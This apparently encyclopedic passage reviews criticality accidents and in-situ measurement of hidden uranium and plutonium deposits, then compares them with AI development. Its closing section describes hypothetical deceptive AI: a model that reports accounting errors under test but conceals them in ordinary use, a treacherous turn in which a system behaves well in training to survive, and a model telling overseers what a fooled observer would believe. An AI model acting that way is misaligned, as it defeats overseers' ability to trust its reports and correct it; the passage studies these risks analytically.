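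The record shows no criticality accidents in storage. Stored items are usually dry and in closed containers, so their contents seldom change and staff can count them. Their arrangement also leaves a large margin. McLaughlin calculated that bringing a typical array of uranium items from k = 0.9 to just above critical would require adding 37% to the mass of every item or increasing the number of items by at least 262%. The lack of storage accidents is consistent with the idea that knowing the physical state helps prevent them, but it does not isolate that cause, because dry material also has a much higher critical mass than solution.

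### When two safeguards depend on one belief

The rule that at least two unlikely, independent things must go wrong before an accident can happen has a name, the double contingency principle.

Independence matters because it lets the probabilities multiply. Suppose, in an invented example, that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 operations for unrelated reasons. Both should then fail together about once in a million operations. Now suppose that once in 10,000 operations staff wrongly believe a vessel is empty, and that this belief defeats both safeguards. If q is the probability of the false belief, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each safeguard fails for other reasons, the probability that both fail is

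P = q + (1 − q)p₁p₂ = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001

This is about 100 times the probability calculated from the two safeguards alone. A third safeguard that relied on the same belief would hardly reduce the risk, because nearly all of it comes from q.

At Y-12, two written rules should have kept the drum away from the drain, but both failed because staff believed the vessels held only clean water. Windscale also appeared to have two safeguards, the low concentration and the small mass of each batch. But these applied only to the incoming batch, so they would keep the transfer vessel safe only if it was empty beforehand. It already held 2 kg of plutonium, which made both safeguards ineffective.

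McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind each of the 22 accidents, but several independent safeguards did not necessarily fail each time, because one false belief can lead to a series of mistakes. Their claim that equipment failure played a minor part or none in all the accidents is too strong. A leaking water valve began the dilution at Idaho in 1978, and they themselves suggest that vessel failure contributed at Novosibirsk. Their narrower finding, that no accident resulted from equipment failure alone, is better supported.

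A safeguard is independent of a belief about a vessel's contents only if it works when that belief is wrong. A narrow vessel, for example, still protects staff who are wrong about how much solution it holds. As further checks, the review recommends that plants inspect, clean or take radiation measurements of all equipment that fissile material could credibly enter, including equipment it is not supposed to enter. It also recommends that staff pass on important data in writing, because mistakes in laboratory results given by telephone led directly to two accidents. To address the reasons people break rules, it says that designers should make the safe equipment easy to use and that managers should encourage staff to report mistakes so that nobody tries to correct them secretly.

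### New vessels and fewer accidents

Several plants replaced their wide vessels after an accident. Los Alamos finished installing narrow equipment before restarting the process that had killed Cecil Kelley. The Siberian Chemical Combine replaced large numbers of vessels between January and September 1964, after which nearly all the vessels in the renovated plant had favourable geometry. Mayak replaced about 94% of the process equipment in the area of its December 1965 accident over the next two or three years. Before 1953, nearly all Soviet process vessels had been wide, to maximise production. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, plants had replaced more than 95% of them by 1968.

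Several earlier accidents had begun with an ordinary transfer into a wide process vessel, but none of the three that followed in Russia did. In December 1968, operators at Mayak poured solvent into a vessel not meant for it. The Siberian accident of 1978 involved metal, and the Novosibirsk vessels had lost their intended shape. This change is some of the best evidence that replacing the vessels worked.

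Accidents also became much rarer, falling from 15 in the nine years from 1957 to 1965 (about 1.7 a year worldwide) to six in the 34 years from 1966 to 1999 (about one every six years). McLaughlin and colleagues credit the lessons of earlier accidents, especially about wide vessels, and greater attention from managers, who paid for full-time criticality specialists and more measurements of critical masses. Plants made these changes at around the same time, so the accident counts cannot show how much each contributed. The counts also do not show the risk per batch, which would require figures for how much material the plants processed.

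In October 2020, the NCSD Education Committee stated that the 1999 accident in Japan was still the last reported anywhere, and the last in the United States was in 1978. It attributed this to national safety standards, stricter hazard assessments, more robust designs and closer oversight, among other changes. If accidents had continued independently at their average rate for 1966 to 1999, the chance of a 21-year gap would have been about 2.5%. The risk has therefore probably fallen further since 1999.

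The main limitation of this record is that it includes only reported accidents. In 1991, McLaughlin counted eight process accidents in 45 years, all involving solutions, and took the small number as a sign that such accidents were very unlikely. Twenty had happened by then, 12 of them in the Soviet Union, including the one with metal ingots.

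## From the 1980s to 2026: measuring material that cannot be seen

McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that plants inspect, clean or take radiation measurements of any equipment that fissile material could credibly enter. Measurement disturbs a plant the least, because staff can estimate the amount of fissile material from the radiation it emits without opening the equipment. This is called nondestructive assay. Radiation staff at Mayak were using a simple form of it in 1957, but it did not alert them to the uranium crust there. Later methods are much better, but a detector's reading still depends on the material's location, its thickness and anything shielding it, as well as its amount.

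### Counting gamma rays and neutrons

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 keV (thousand electronvolts), and plutonium-239 emits some at 414 keV. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can therefore identify the isotope inside a pipe, and the number of gamma rays it counts per second gives an indication of the amount. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of Holdup Plant-Wide* (Russo, 2005), a Los Alamos guide, describes portable detectors that weigh about 1 kg including shielding. Each has a sodium iodide crystal behind a short tube, the collimator, which limits the crystal's field of view. The surveyor points the tube at the equipment and takes a reading, then plugs the tube with lead or tungsten and takes another. Subtracting the second reading from the first removes the counts caused by radiation from the rest of the room.

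A large plant may need thousands of readings, some taken from ladders or with the detector on a long pole, so surveyors may spend only 5 to 15 seconds on each. Sodium iodide detectors blur nearby energies together. In uranium recycled from reactors, for example, a gamma ray at 238 keV can interfere with the one at 186 keV. Germanium detectors distinguish energies more sharply, but one weighs about 10 kg with its shield, which makes it impractical for surveying a whole plant.

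Neutrons penetrate heavy equipment and thick deposits much better than gamma rays. Plutonium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and each such fission releases several neutrons at once. Surveyors can distinguish these from the background by counting only neutrons that arrive together. Uranium does this too rarely for the method to work well, but it also emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of fluorine. Surveyors in enrichment plants can therefore measure deposits of uranium fluorides by counting all the neutrons. To convert that count into a mass, they have to know that the uranium is combined with fluorine.

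### Points, lines and areas

Every deposit has a different shape, and a plant cannot make a reference sample to match each one. Around 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, published guides that simplified the problem, and Los Alamos revised the approach about ten years later. In this generalized-geometry method, the surveyor measures from far enough away to treat the deposit as a point, a line or an area.

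Calibration requires only one small sample of known mass. The surveyor places it a known distance in front of the detector, 40 cm in Russo's examples, and then moves it sideways in steps to find how quickly the detector's sensitivity falls off. These readings give the constants K for all three shapes. If C is the count rate after subtracting the background and r is the distance to the deposit, the formulas are:

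| Model | What the detector should see | Result | True mass if the deposit is 60 cm away and the surveyor assumes 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | A small spot in the centre of its view | K × C × r², in grams | 2.25 times the estimate |
| Line | A narrow strip running right across its view | K × C × r, in grams per cm | 1.5 times the estimate |
| Area | A sheet that fills its view | K × C, in grams per cm² | Same as the estimate |

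Doubling the detector's distance from a point source cuts the count to a quarter. For a long pipe, the count only halves, because the detector also covers twice the length. For a large sheet, the count stays the same, because the detector covers four times the area. The last column could apply to a duct 20 cm deep if the surveyor stood below it and assumed that the material lay on the bottom of the duct when it was stuck to the top.

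Choosing the wrong model causes larger errors. At 40 cm, one of Russo's detectors has at least half its peak sensitivity to 186 keV gamma rays across a strip 23 cm wide. For a bell-shaped response, this is equivalent to full sensitivity over about 24.5 cm. A surveyor might take a single reading at the middle of a pipe 1 metre long. The same count would indicate 100 g of uranium-235 if it is all in one lump directly in front of the detector, but about 410 g if it is spread evenly along the pipe. The detector would hardly register a lump near one end.

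More readings can solve this problem. Russo shows that readings spaced at 70% of the 23 cm width, or every 16 cm, overlap to give nearly uniform sensitivity along the pipe. If the surveyor treats each reading as part of a line and adds them up, the total is about right whether the material is in a lump or an even layer. But this requires access to the whole pipe, with enough room to stand back from it.

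Plants do not always have that room. Specialists from Los Alamos and from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, addressed this problem in *Models for gamma-ray holdup measurements at duct contact*. When surveyors held the detector against a duct, they could convert the count into a mass only if they knew how wide the deposit was.

The equipment also absorbs gamma rays. For plutonium in gloveboxes, Russo gives correction factors from 1.1 for a lead-lined glove to 6.2 for steel plates on the floor. A surveyor who did not know about the plates and used 1.1 would report less than a fifth of the plutonium beneath them.

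### Why a thick deposit can look like a thin one

Uranium is very good at absorbing its own gamma rays. Those from the far side of a thick deposit have to cross the rest of it to reach the detector, and many do not get through. For a uniform layer of thickness t, the fraction that escapes towards the detector is

(1 − e^(−μt)) / (μt)

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material absorbs gamma rays of that energy. For the uranium oxide U₃O₈ at 186 keV, Russo gives a coefficient of 1.26 cm² per gram. If the oxide has a density of 2.4 g per cubic centimetre, somewhat more than the crust at Novosibirsk, μ is about 3 per cm. A layer 1 cm thick then shows the detector (1 − e^(−3)) / 3, or 32%, of its gamma rays.

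| Thickness of oxide (cm) | Uranium present (g per cm²) | Fraction of gamma rays that escape | Uranium indicated, without correction (g per cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 52% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 32% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 17% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 7% | 0.68 |

Once a layer of uranium is more than about 1 cm thick, extra thickness hardly changes the detector's reading. A 5 cm layer contains two and a half times as much uranium as a 2 cm layer but gives almost the same reading.

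Russo's method corrects for self-absorption by inverting the formula to calculate the true thickness from the apparent one. This works well for thin deposits, but as the deposit gets thicker, a small error in the count causes a large error in the mass. For the 1 cm layer, a count 5% too low would give a thickness of 0.8 cm, and one 5% too high would give 2.0 cm. A count 6% too high would give no solution, because no layer of that oxide could emit so many gamma rays.

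Russo therefore recommends rejecting any reading within about three standard deviations of this ceiling. The surveyor can then count longer, use a more penetrating gamma ray or measure neutrons. If none of these works, the plant may have to clean out the equipment. One of her examples is a line of uranium oxide measured at 186 keV. The practical limit there is 0.7 g of uranium per cm², or about 3.4 mm of the oxide in the table.

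Absorption is less of a problem when measuring plutonium, because its oxide absorbs 414 keV gamma rays only about a fifth as strongly as uranium oxide absorbs 186 keV ones. For low-enriched uranium, surveyors can use the 1,001 keV gamma rays associated with uranium-238, which the oxide absorbs about 17 times less strongly than those at 186 keV, although a thin deposit may emit too few to measure in a short count. Highly enriched uranium contains little uranium-238, so this method is least useful for the uranium with the smallest critical mass.

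Most holdup is thin, and Russo puts the average effect of self-absorption across a plant at no more than a few percent. But this average gives little reassurance about criticality safety, because the deposits that could become critical are the thick ones.

### When the measurement depends on the answer

To correct for self-absorption, the surveyor needs the mass per square centimetre. A reading of a pipe gives the mass per centimetre of length, so the surveyor has to divide it by the width of the deposit, which is hidden inside the pipe.

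Suppose that a count indicates 4 g of uranium per cm of pipe before this correction. With Russo's coefficient for uranium oxide, the same count gives a corrected figure of 5.1 g per cm if the deposit is 15 cm wide, 6.1 g if it is 10 cm wide, 8.0 g if it is 7.5 cm wide and about 20 g if it is 6 cm wide.

A second correction partly offsets this error. The edges of a wide deposit lie away from the centre of the detector's view, where the detector is less sensitive, so the surveyor increases the estimate to allow for the width. Someone who assumes too narrow a deposit will make this correction too small and the self-absorption correction too large. Russo recommends using the same assumed width in both so that the errors tend to cancel, which works best for thin deposits. In the example, this only slightly narrows the range of estimates for assumed widths between 7.5 and 15 cm, to between about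 5.4 and 7.6 g per cm.

Surveyors have tried to measure how much gamma radiation a deposit absorbs, instead of guessing, by shining gamma rays from a separate source through the equipment. This works for containers in a laboratory, but Russo reports that in holdup measurements it typically led to biases of 100% or more, because surveyors knew too little about what else was in the beam. For complicated machines, she recommends simulating several possible arrangements, such as uranium along the axis, throughout the interior or on the inner wall, to find out how much the assumed arrangement changes the result.

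The estimate is always too low if it leaves out any of the three corrections (for absorption by the equipment, the width of the deposit and self-absorption). Unlike the random errors of short counts, this bias does not average out over many readings. Russo considers a 10% bias generally unimportant for a single deposit but serious for the total in a plant. For criticality safety, an underestimate is also more dangerous than an overestimate.

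*Evaluation of the Integrated Holdup Measurement System with the M3CA* reports six years of measurements in which Russo, Sprinkle and colleagues tested the method on sealed samples of uranium and plutonium that they had placed in pipes, ducts and other equipment. This is a good test of the calibration and of the point, line and area models, but a weaker test of performance on real deposits, whose thickness and chemical form may be unknown. To test that, surveyors have to compare their estimates with the amount of material removed when someone opens the equipment.

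### Recommendation 2007-1

The body that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites reported three cases in which later work had shown an estimate to be wrong. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety-Related In Situ Nondestructive Assay of Radioactive Materials* (2007), known as Recommendation 2007-1, describes them as follows:

| Equipment | What surveyors assumed | Estimate | What was really there |
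|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pipe 6 inches (15.2 cm) wide at Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant | A layer 6 mm deep along the bottom | About 1 kg | A solid plug filling the pipe, with nearly twice as much material |
| Exhaust filter at Y-12 | Material only on the front face | A few hundred grams | Material throughout the filter, several times the estimate |
| Another exhaust filter at Y-12 | Material at the point where they measured | No significant deposit found | A significant deposit elsewhere in the filter |

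In all three cases the plant had unknowingly broken its criticality limits. The Hanford pipe was just within the Department of Energy's (DOE's) limit of 15.4 cm for plutonium solution, but that limit does not apply to a solid plug.

In the first two cases, the estimate can be compared directly with a later finding, and it was too low by a factor of about two in one and several in the other. The Board chose these cases because the measurements had gone wrong, so they do not show how accurate a typical measurement is. They do show that an error of this size can go unnoticed until someone takes the equipment apart, even at sites with long experience of such measurements. Repeating the measurement would not necessarily have helped. Surveyors checked the second Y-12 filter periodically and got it wrong each time because they kept measuring in the same place.

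The Board found that DOE relied heavily on these measurements for safety but had no requirements for how to make them. Technical standards existed, including a series from the American Society for Testing and Materials, but sites did not have to follow them. Each site had corrected its own mistake, apparently without telling the others. Research had moved towards detecting theft and smuggling, and the Board doubted that this would produce the instruments needed for safety work.

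It recommended that DOE find every place where a site used such measurements to show compliance with a safety limit, and check that the assumptions were cautious enough. It also recommended training standards, consistent correction factors, and new plants designed to trap less material. Designers could choose measuring points where deposits were most likely to form, and staff could take readings there before any material arrived, giving later surveys a clean baseline that the older plants lacked.

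DOE accepted the recommendation in June 2007 and sent a plan in October. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2008) found the plan deficient in several respects, and DOE agreed to correct it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2012), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, later reported that the work was complete. DOE had set up a technical support group to review every three years whether new measuring technology was needed, and sites were to review each year whether their existing equipment was adequate.

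The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) agreed to close the recommendation in March 2013. It called further improvements that DOE had identified during the work "paramount" and encouraged DOE to share what sites had learned from dismantling old plants. Dismantling is the best opportunity to compare estimates with the material actually present. The closure shows that DOE had completed its commitments, but a series of such comparisons would be stronger evidence that the measurements had become more accurate.

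### Nuclear Fuel Services, 6 March 2006

Better measurement methods would not have prevented some serious incidents, because people had seen the material and misjudged what it was. NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007) describes one at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee. Workers opened and drained some unused filters so they could move the glovebox enclosing them, but did not reseal the system tightly. During the next transfer of highly enriched uranium solution, about 35 litres leaked into the glovebox, ran out through its drains and spread over the floor.

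Workers at Erwin had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox on several earlier occasions, whereas nobody at Y-12 had remarked on the yellow liquid there in 1958. The Erwin supervisors plausibly assumed that it was natural uranium solution left from the first tests of the process, so they did not investigate fully. Solutions of natural and highly enriched uranium can look the same, but they present very different dangers because natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235 and highly enriched uranium is at least 20%. A laboratory analysis would have distinguished them.

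The glovebox was large enough for the solution to become critical, and nothing prevented solution from collecting in it. Investigators later found that solution could also have collected in an elevator pit in the floor. The NRC concluded that the whole transfer contained enough solution to have caused a criticality accident in either place. Such an accident would probably have given at least one worker a dose large enough to cause acute illness or death.

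The company removed the glovebox and its pipes and filled the pit with concrete. This, like fitting a narrow vessel, removed the need to know how much solution was in the pit. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reported that the public did not learn of the spill until 2007. Counts of known accidents leave out near misses like this one, even when regulators have investigated them.

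### Columbia, 2016

In May 2016, staff at Westinghouse's fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina, cleaned out a scrubber, a large vessel that washes the gases drawn from other equipment. They removed 197 kg of green sludge and solid chunks from its inlet section. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016) gives the uranium content as 87.5 kg, three times the limit of 29 kg.

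The plant handled uranium enriched to no more than 5%, which has a much larger critical mass than highly enriched uranium. Even so, 29 kg left no margin, because it was the smallest mass of this uranium that could become critical under ideal conditions, as a sphere of oxide and water surrounded by a good reflector.

Westinghouse's safety evaluation rated a large deposit as very unlikely. The analysts assumed that little uranium powder would reach the scrubber, that most of it would dissolve in the water sprayed inside, and that fresh water would keep diluting it, but the deposit was mostly insoluble. They had considered a sudden inflow of uranium but not a gradual build-up.

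The plant appeared to have several safeguards, but this one mistake about chemistry weakened more than one of them.

| Safeguard | Why it did not reveal or prevent the deposit |
|---|---|
| Water spray in the inlet | It was meant to wash away material that would mostly dissolve, and some nozzles did not point where the safety evaluation required |
| Monthly samples of the scrubber liquid | They could not reveal the build-up, because the uranium was mostly in solids that did not dissolve |
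| Annual inspection and cleaning of the scrubber | Staff did not detect and remove the deposit before it exceeded the limit |
| Quarterly inspections of the ducts | Staff recorded deposits but did not tell the criticality specialists |
| Quarterly gamma-ray surveys | Readings never reached the level that required action |

The gamma-ray surveys should have been the best defence against a false belief about chemistry, because they detect uranium whether or not it dissolves. But they could not show how much uranium was present, and the readings varied with who took them and how. Even with a better survey, a thick deposit would have been harder to judge because uranium absorbs some of its own gamma rays, but the NRC inspectors do not attribute the failure to this self-absorption.

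Staff had seen clear warning signs when they looked inside the ductwork. In February 2015 they recorded a coating of green crystals up to 2.5 cm thick in the duct leading to the scrubber, and in March, 64 kg of material in ductwork upstream of it. The safety evaluation called for cleaning out anything more than a slight dusting, but the procedures told staff to notify the criticality specialists only if they found more than 19 kg. Even the report of 64 kg did not reach the specialists. Samples from such deposits went to the people who kept the plant's uranium accounts.

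The belief that the material would dissolve also affected how staff interpreted the evidence in 2016. In late April, about 20 kg of the deposit fell from the roof of the inlet while operators were washing it with a pressure hose. The process engineer told them to keep washing, saying it would dissolve. Two weeks later they reported that it had not. Laboratory results on 30 May indicated that the material was rich in uranium, and the engineer passed them to the criticality staff. But the plant restarted the scrubber on 2 June, the day the last results arrived, and plant management did not learn of the problem until 13 July. Staff had believed that the deposit was mostly fluoride and that the samples were unrepresentative.

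The plant then shut the scrubber down again and found that another 5.06 kg of uranium had collected in six weeks. At that rate, the inlet would have reached its 29 kg limit in about 34 weeks, so annual cleaning could not have kept it within the limit. Collecting 87.5 kg would have taken about two years, so either uranium had been arriving faster before, or the previous year's cleaning had left a large amount behind.

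Westinghouse used the six-week figure to set a new cleaning schedule and restarted the scrubber on 20 July. The packing just behind the inlet gives the liquid a larger surface for absorbing gases. Nobody had fully examined it because its front face looked clean. Later that month, staff shut the scrubber down for a third time, examined the packing section and removed 255 kg of material from it. This section had also exceeded its uranium limit. Staff had repeated the mistake made at Novosibirsk in 1996, when workers found uranium in one vessel and did not check the next ones.

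### How close the scrubber came

Westinghouse calculated that k for the deposit, as staff found it, was about 0.89, and that reaching the licence limit of 0.98 would have taken another 310 kg of uranium. The NRC inspectors rejected this as a measure of how dangerous the scrubber had been. The calculation assumed a compound that is 57% uranium, but samples averaged 41%, and the composition varied from layer to layer. It also assumed an enrichment of 4.1%, while the plant's normal enrichment in 2016 was about 4.4%.

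Their main objection concerned the deposit's shape. Most of it lay in a trough at the bottom of the inlet, which kept it spread out. The inspectors thought that it had probably formed elsewhere and that the pressure washing had happened to move it there. Their calculations indicated that the same material could have become critical in a more compact arrangement, such as a hemispherical mound. The two sides agreed that the deposit was subcritical where it lay but disagreed about how much reassurance that gave. The inspectors' view is more useful for judging the plant's safety, because operators with hoses had been rearranging the material for weeks without knowing that it was rich in uranium.

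The inspectors found similar untested assumptions in several of the plant's other evaluations of ventilation equipment. After the discovery, Westinghouse gave its surveyors clearer instructions on where and how to take gamma-ray readings. The NRC later issued an order setting out the company's commitments. It imposed no civil penalty because of those commitments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues order to Westinghouse fuel facility*.

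The plant also had an earlier warning in 2004, when uranium built up in its incinerator at a higher concentration than staff expected. Ten years later the company audited its ventilation safeguards. According to the NRC inspectors, the auditors checked that staff had copied each safeguard correctly from the safety evaluation into the operating procedures, but not whether the safeguard worked.

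## The comparison with AI: a theory of agents and the facts about one model

Westinghouse's analysts at Columbia could calculate how much uranium was dangerous, but they were wrong about how much would collect in one scrubber. AI developers may face a similar problem. Some researchers hope for a theory of agents, meaning systems that choose actions according to the outcomes they aim at. Even with a correct theory, developers would still have to find out what a particular trained model aims at.

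This comparison between AI and the criticality accidents in processing plants appears to be original to this reference, although its parts come from an existing debate.

### From aims and beliefs to actions

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all possible outcomes o

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is the value it places on that outcome. P represents the agent's beliefs and U its aims. We can't predict anything with this formula until we specify P and U, just as we can't calculate k with the one-group formula until we know the solution's concentration and the vessel's dimensions.

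Nobody writes the aims or beliefs of a modern AI model into it by hand. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into repetitive mathematical structures. A fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the weights while processing trillions of words. The engineers choose the structure, the data and the scoring, and any aims or beliefs encoded in the finished weights are by-products.

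These by-products may not match what the engineers wanted. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a search through many possible programs may find one that pursues its own objective. That objective has to produce good results on the examples the search checks, but it can differ from what the engineers wanted in other cases. In the paper's example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find a system that likes kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

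An invented example shows how the same theory can give different predictions for two models that behave identically in tests. Both models keep accounts and discover they have made an error. Model A aims to keep accurate accounts, while Model B aims for its overseer's approval. That approval is 0.6 for a reported error, 1 for accounts that look clean, and 0 for a concealed error that the overseer finds.

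| Situation | Chance that the overseer finds a concealed error | B's expected approval if it reports | B's expected approval if it conceals | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 0.6 | 0.05 | Reports | Reports |
| Ordinary use | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | Reports | Conceals |

Model B reports an error whenever its estimate of the chance of discovery is above 40%. Since both models report every error in the test, even a thousand such tests leave the odds between A and B unchanged. Expected utility theory is correct for both models, but someone who doesn't know which model they have cannot use the theory to predict how it will behave in ordinary use.

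With a correct theory of agents, someone could work out what a system will do from its aims and beliefs. But training does not specify those aims and beliefs, and more than one set can produce the behaviour that training rewards. So no one can certify a particular model from the theory alone, just as no one could tell from a ledger entry of "1 kg plutonium" which of four physical states the plutonium was in.

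The second step is the most open to challenge. A theory of training, unlike a theory of agents, might let developers predict a model's aims from its data and scoring. Developers also have better records of training than many plants had of their tanks. Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that researchers know what language models learn to predict and how training adjusts them, and for some open models they also know the data. But nobody yet has a theory that predicts a model's aims from these facts. Developers are in a similar position to a plant that has a full list of what went into a tank but lacks the chemistry to work out which layer the plutonium is in.

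### The nuclear examples already in use

The best-known nuclear comparisons in this debate come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI far more capable than humanity would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods and understanding. They describe AI models as "grown, not crafted". According to Kraus, they compare engineers with parents, who know how to make a baby but know almost nothing about how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) includes a gentler comparison, with a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant without learning how it works.

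On the book's website, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a university sports stand in 1942. Fermi had the operators withdraw a control rod until k was about 1.0006, roughly 9 cents above critical (prompt critical was k = 1.0065). The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. It kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted, until he shut the pile down. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster when the usual safety precautions were missing, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

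They also discuss Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test with three times the expected yield. The designers knew that the fuel contained lithium-7 but wrongly thought it would add nothing to the yield. In most processing accidents, by contrast, people understood the physics but didn't know the physical state of the material.

| Case | General theory | Facts about the particular system |
|---|---|---|
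| Chicago Pile-1 | Right | Right |
| Castle Bravo | Wrong about lithium-7 | Right about the fuel |
| Y-12, 1958 | Right | Wrong about what a vessel held |
| A present-day AI model | Unsettled | All the weights are available, but researchers understand little of what they mean |

The processing accidents complicate the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from Fermi, because they show that people who understand a process still need to check its contents routinely. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that inspectors and rulebooks would have been of little use if nobody had understood the pile. But Fermi's own team had assembled the pile from uranium and graphite, so it knew what was in it. At Y-12, solution moved between vessels for hours. The staff there understood chain reactions well enough, but someone needed to look at the liquid-level panel.

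Other uses of nuclear physics in this debate concern speed and thresholds, not material that had collected unseen. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the analogy for rapid AI progress rests on a pile's abrupt change from almost inert to extremely reactive. According to *Book Review*, an essay that largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, their lessons from Chernobyl are about fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced".

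### An unfinished theory

Plants had a reliable theory of neutrons by the 1950s. Researchers have no comparable theory of agents, and Demski and Garrabrant, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe some of what is missing. Most existing theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, outside the game and able to affect it only through the controller. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It may also have to reason about its own workings.

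In one of their examples, a program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It is designed to get as much money as possible and can examine its own code. It searches for proofs about the result of each choice, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more. If it proves "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0", it takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, the second half of the statement has a false condition, and ordinary logic counts such statements as true. The proof is therefore sound, although the choice is absurd. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that a program of this design will always find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

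They do not expect real AI systems to fail in this particular way. They take the puzzle as a sign that the basic concepts are wrong, and hope that better ones will help future developers analyse the internal properties of their systems. Even if better theory helped in this way, developers would still have to examine the model itself.

A second line of theory, the coherence arguments, is meant to show that capable systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. Someone could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. The agent's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy, in this case refusing every swap, is better. On this argument, a capable system should lose such inconsistencies and come to pursue a stable set of goals.

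*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the mathematics. It denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk following dominated strategies. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, because one can always write

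U(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happens, and 0 for every other history

A robot that only ever turns left maximises a function of this sort. So being able to describe a system as maximising utility does not show that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. She and Shah can both be right, since a tendency need not be a logical necessity. But even if every capable system ends up with goals, a developer could not infer from that alone which goals a particular system has.

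### Testing a system that nobody can read

Without a finished theory, a developer can try to fill in that blank by watching what a model does. Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified problem to show how little certainty this gives. In their problem, someone needs a program that only prints 1, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe. This person cannot understand the code, so they run the program and watch its output.

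Some programs print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Among all programs of length L, let BB(L) be the longest delay before a first 0. To be sure that a program of that length is safe, the tester has to see it print BB(L) ones. BB(L), a form of the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, because a small addition to a program can lengthen the delay enormously. Replacing "10^9" with "9^9^9" adds one character and raises the delay from a billion steps to a number with about 370 million digits. Averaging over all programs of length L does not help much, because their number grows only exponentially with L, and BB(L) divided by an exponential still grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

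This is a strong argument against certainty but a weaker one against confidence, because it covers every possible program, including strange ones that training would be unlikely to produce, and delaying misbehaviour for a long time does not by itself improve a model's training score. Demski and Garrabrant also worry about what they call a treacherous turn. A system that recognises that it is in training might perform well in order to survive, and look for signs that training has ended. Its failures would not occur at random, so a good average score would be poor evidence of how it would behave when it matters most.

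A developer could also ask the model directly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is harder than it looks. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so the diamond still appears to be there. The system's internal calculations may represent the theft, so its developers train it to answer questions about the diamond and grade its answers in cases where they are confident of the truth.

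The system could earn equally good marks by reporting what its own calculations imply about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe and giving that as its answer. The two answers differ only when the person has been misled by the cameras, and the developers cannot mark those cases correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a series of training methods that might favour the first kind of answer, and for each describe a situation in which it could fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their failure to find one does not show that ordinary training usually produces the second kind.

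Something similar happened by accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, when a laboratory's wrong figure matched the supervisor's mistaken expectation and so seemed to confirm it. A model that had learned the second method would regularly give its overseers that kind of false confirmation.

### The case for learning by testing

Kraus doubts that people need to solve these problems in theory before they can make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which favoured organisms that reproduce but produced humans who like ice cream. Kraus points out that AI companies can pause development, inspect the results, introduce new test cases and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. They can also use present systems to make the next generation safer, then repeat the process. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could monitor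 more capable ones by continuously reading their memories, emails and other outputs.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely works under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests with expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus answers that they do not explain why the two should be so sharply separated. If capabilities grow more gradually, methods that work on one generation could, with corrections, work on the next. He does not claim that they will, and he thinks it is far too early for sceptics of the danger to declare victory.

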